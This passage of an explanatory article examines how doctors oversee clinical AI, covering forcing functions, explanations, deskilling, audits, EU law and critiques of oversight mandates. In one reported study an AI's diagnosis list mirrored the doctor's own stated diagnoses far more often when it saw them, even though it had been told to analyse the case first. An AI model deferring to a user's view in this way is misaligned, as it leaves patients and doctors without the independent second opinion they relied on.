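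The doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher (interval 1 to 16).

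Committing to an answer first did not make these doctors more accurate, and may have made them less accurate. But the AI's answers were usually better than theirs, so a doctor who stuck to her own answer usually did worse. A fair test of this safeguard needs cases in which the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not plant any errors in its advice.

Committing to a diagnosis first also made the AI's opinion less independent, because the doctors had told it what they thought. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% when it had not. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the facts of the case without her own diagnosis.

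The doctors who committed first took about a minute longer per case, though the difference could also be due to chance.

Cognitive forcing functions are interfaces that make people think before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in fields such as medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants tried to make meals healthier by picking the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choosing a replacement. Some saw an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation, while others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it.

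| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as with explanations, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some correct suggestions. In the override formula, it raised *c*, the share of errors people correct, and probably also *f*, the rate of false overrides. Forcing is therefore most useful where missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

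People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing designs than other people did. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%, while the change among other people (3% to 6%) could have been chance. Those who benefited most also liked the forcing designs less than the simple explanations. An employer that chose software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the safeguard.

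Forcing interventions can also fail. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People who are made to pause may still lack the knowledge to use the extra time to think.

Paying people for accuracy may motivate them to check AI advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to an AI almost never declined to answer, even though its advice was usually wrong. When paid for accuracy, they sought and followed the advice less often and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. That is worrying for medicine, where admitting uncertainty leads a doctor to order another test. A hospital also cannot easily pay for accuracy when it may not learn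 for months whether a diagnosis was right.

A hospital could instead plant errors among the AI's recommendations. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If an AI is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 recommendations and the hospital plants another 20 errors, the doctor encounters three times as many errors, which gives her more reason to stay alert. The hospital also learns what share of errors she catches. But the hospital has to stop any planted error she misses from reaching a patient, and invented errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own.

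### Explanations that do not help people check

Developers often offer explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see the AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a test of this theory by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians real cases of patients struggling to breathe, with an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on.

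Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Reasonably accurate advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 with it. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not prevent this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

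*AI Watchdog* cites five earlier experiments, with 731 participants, that may explain why. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A colonoscopist can check a box around a possible growth by looking inside it. A clinician using a heatmap has to work out what the highlighted area shows and whether it bears on the diagnosis, which is not much easier than reading the X-ray herself.

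Other studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. Written explanations may even do harm. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors.

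An AI could make checking easier by giving the doctor facts she can verify quickly. If it listed the records it had used, the dizzy woman's doctor could see in seconds that last week's blood test was missing. This would not catch every error, since an AI can read the right blood test and misinterpret it.

### Practice and tests without AI

None of these safeguards works if the doctor can no longer recognise a wrong answer. Aviation has faced this problem for longer than medicine. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automated systems does not reinforce pilots' manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when the workload is low, and to keep the automation on when the workload is high or the route demands precision. A hospital could similarly have doctors handle routine cases without the AI on quiet days.

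Flying by hand gives pilots practice in only some of the skills they need. The airline pilots Casner studied could still control the aircraft but had trouble keeping track of where it was, and pilots don't practise that skill when they steer while the computer navigates. Likewise, a doctor who examines her patient unaided but lets the AI put the findings together is not practising diagnosis.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed support for scheduling work without AI as a safeguard. Doctors in both Poland and Japan were already getting unaided practice, but detection without AI fell only in Poland. If the Polish fall was real and came from reduced effort, more unaided days might not have prevented it.

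Regular testing would at least show whether performance is falling. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that medicine could learn from airlines, whose pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He also suggested building AI tools that periodically test or coach their users.

A doctor's ordinary results vary too much to show whether their skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need to compare about 800 of the doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced with 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 76 each in the whole study. A fixed set of recorded cases would work better, because differences between patients would not affect the comparison and no patient would be at risk.

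A doctor who diagnosed 20 old cases every three months, at six minutes each, would spend eight hours a year on them. Working out her own answer to all 1,000 of her yearly cases would take 100 hours. With the old cases she would also learn the right answers, which she often doesn't when a patient goes elsewhere. But 80 cases are only 8% of her yearly total, so this would preserve much of her skill only if well-chosen cases teach more than ordinary ones. Because people try harder when they know they are being tested, such tests could detect lost ability but not everyday carelessness. To detect carelessness, the hospital could have colleagues review randomly chosen recordings of routine colonoscopies.

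*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have started to adopt safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In a 2019 guideline, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned that detection software might deskill doctors and make them over-reliant. It suggested using such software only if high-quality studies at several hospitals showed that it was accurate. Checks like these can keep out a bad tool, but hospitals also have to measure their doctors' performance, because the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell after they began using a kind of software that had done well in trials.

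*Augmentation or erosion?* also recommends periodic tests of unaided competence, but says nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. No one has yet compared hospitals that require practice with hospitals that do not, so the case for requiring it rests mainly on aviation and on what psychologists know about memory.

### Assistants that make learners think

Trainees still have to acquire the skills that experienced doctors need to keep, so an assistant that suits one group may harm the other. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that diagnostic reasoning may weaken if trainees treat language models as "answer engines" instead of tools for reflection. An assistant for trainees could first ask what might be causing a patient's dizziness, then which of those causes would be most dangerous to miss, and give its own diagnosis only after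 the trainee had committed to one.

The school experiments partly support this design. A GPT-4 tutor limited to guidance avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to exam results, but many students in Tennessee barely used a tutor that withheld answers. A trainee can also get the answer from another chatbot on her phone. Having students solve problems in class with their laptops closed is crude but easy to enforce. Rohini Ganjoo sometimes does this at the George Washington University, the AAMC reports.

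Trainees also need practice at finding errors. A committee at the University of Missouri's medical school proposed exercises in which students separate the accurate parts of an AI's output from the invented ones. These exercises help only students who already know enough medicine to tell the difference, which is a reason to teach reasoning without AI first.

In a clinic, withholding the AI's diagnosis from a trainee could delay a patient's care. To avoid this, the supervisor could see the diagnosis immediately while the trainee works on the case, and share it as soon as the patient needs a decision. This takes more of the supervisor's time than letting the trainee copy the answer, so the hospital has to pay for the teaching even though the AI has already produced a diagnosis.

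### Moving oversight from cases to systems

People find it hard to check everything attentively, so some health services have changed what staff check. In MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, an AI chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Radiologists did much less reading, and the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

Radiologists may be less vigilant when an AI has given a mammogram a low score. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British mammogram readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without its help and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

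If the same thing had happened often in Sweden, more women would have developed symptoms of cancer between screenings. But the rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The best estimate is a fall of 12%, though the statistical interval allows for a rise of up to 18%. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of all cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms among healthy women. This is the best evidence that a health service can reduce human checking safely, though it comes from one national programme using one AI system. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

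Screening for diabetic eye disease has gone further, with an autonomous system that clears patients without a specialist looking at their images. In its 900-patient trial, the AI correctly flagged 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates, the AI would send 171 people to a specialist, of whom 87 have it, and clear the other 829, including 13 who have it.

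Oversight of those 829 people depends on an audit. If specialists examine a random 200 of them, they should find about three missed cases. If they find nine, the AI is probably catching only about 60% of the disease, and the clinic should stop using it until somebody finds out why. A new camera or a different mix of patients could cause such a decline without clinic staff noticing.

The Epic Sepsis Model, the sepsis system that did badly in outside testing, shows what can happen without such an audit. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before anyone independent evaluated it. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. At those rates, if 66 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the system catches 22, misses 44 and raises about 160 false alarms. Doctors will almost certainly notice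 the false alarms, but the system doesn't show them which 44 patients it missed.

Auditors also have to check whether the system predicts the right thing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another commercial program, which chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted costs well, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so it selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse checking the selected patients would have found that they did need help, but would not have seen the equally ill people the program had passed over.

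Few hospitals seem to have a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing an AI system after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported such an arrangement. Some hospitals may have had one that the researchers did not mention.

Doctors' notes could help auditors. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that doctors be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an AI's advice, and record their reasons. Recording reasons for both would avoid the problem Sterz and colleagues identified, where a person has to write a report only if she overrides the system. But a busy doctor may soon paste the same sentence into every record, so auditors would still need to compare a sample of decisions with what happened to the patients.

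### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include most medical devices that use AI and many systems for recruitment, credit and policing. A general chatbot usually falls outside this category, even when someone asks it about her dizziness.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output (automation bias). Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

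These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but the trial of trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have or what share of errors she must catch.

Article 14 also does not yet bind anyone. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

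Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use, but the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the GDPR.

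The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have said that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Under this ruling, whose judgement settles the question matters more than who has the formal right to decide, and the same distinction separates delegation from taking advice.

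### When an overseer makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that forbid purely automated decisions, stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government can answer any objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. They also let agencies and software companies shift the blame to that official.

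The Loomis case fits this description. The Wisconsin court let judges see COMPAS scores on the understanding that they would use them carefully, but it had no evidence that judges could. If the court had considered only whether the score was accurate and fair enough for sentencing, the judge's discretion would not have made COMPAS more acceptable.

Much of the medical evidence supports Green too. Clinicians followed biased models even when a heatmap showed the bias, and hospitals with qualified doctors used a sepsis model without discovering how poorly it performed. But people aren't always bad overseers. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer serious errors than those working alone, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers when an AI chose which mammograms needed two readers. Patients may also need a person to hear their appeals and give them reasons, even if human review doesn't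 improve accuracy. Green's objection is strongest against rules that assume oversight works without requiring anyone to test it.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that choice, show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For a hospital, the evidence could include how often its doctors catch errors planted in the AI's advice and how often they reject correct advice. If they catch 5% of the planted errors, the hospital would have to justify using the AI by its accuracy alone.

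European regulators could do part of this without a new law, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". They could ask developers to test whether typical users can do so under a normal workload. If regulators accept a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a training certificate as enough, a developer could comply while its users miss nearly every error. Article 22 carries a similar risk, because an organisation can escape it by adding a human reviewer and so has a reason to add one even if the reviewer achieves nothing.

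Testing a good system takes time, and patients can suffer while they wait for it. At the Swedish detection rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women would find about 140 fewer cancers if it spent a year gathering evidence before adopting the AI, though some of those cancers might never have harmed anyone. A regulator could shorten the delay by letting a few clinics start early if they randomise patients and publish the results.
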